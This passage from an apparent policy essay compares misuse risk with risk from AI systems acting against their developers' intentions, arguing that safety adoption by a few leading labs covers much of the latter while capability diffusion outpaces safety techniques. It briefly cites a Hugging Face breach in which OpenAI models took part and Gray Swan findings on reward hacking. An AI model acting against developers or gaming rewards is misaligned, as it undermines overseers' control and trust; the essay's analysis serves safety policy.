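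Government policy still focuses mainly on leading developers. The White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers some closed frontier models but not yet open ones, according to The Next Web. Such a policy could protect most use but still leave determined attackers able to turn to open models.

### When the system itself misbehaves

The danger from systems that act against their developers' intentions depends mainly on which systems are capable enough to do serious damage and how well their own developers control them. Unlike misuse, this danger doesn't require a malicious user, who would choose the least protected model.

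At present, those systems are mostly at the leading companies, often before release. Controls inside OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, in which its models took part, but better safeguards at Mistral or Alibaba would have made no difference. For this kind of risk, a technique that only three companies adopt could cover most of the danger, even if an adoption rate of 33% looks poor.

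The weakest-link problem remains, but only among developers whose systems could do serious harm by themselves. One careless company in that group could cause an accident however careful the others were. Gray Swan's results on reward hacking suggest that large American developers' models vary greatly in how reliably they behave.

The group also grows as other developers catch up. If they need four to eight months to match a capability but one to two years to adopt the corresponding safety technique, they will have systems as capable as today's leading ones before they have the means to control them. The estimates are rough and measure different things, so the actual delay could be shorter. The leading developers could shorten it by publishing more about how they train their models to behave, the part of their safety work they currently explain least.
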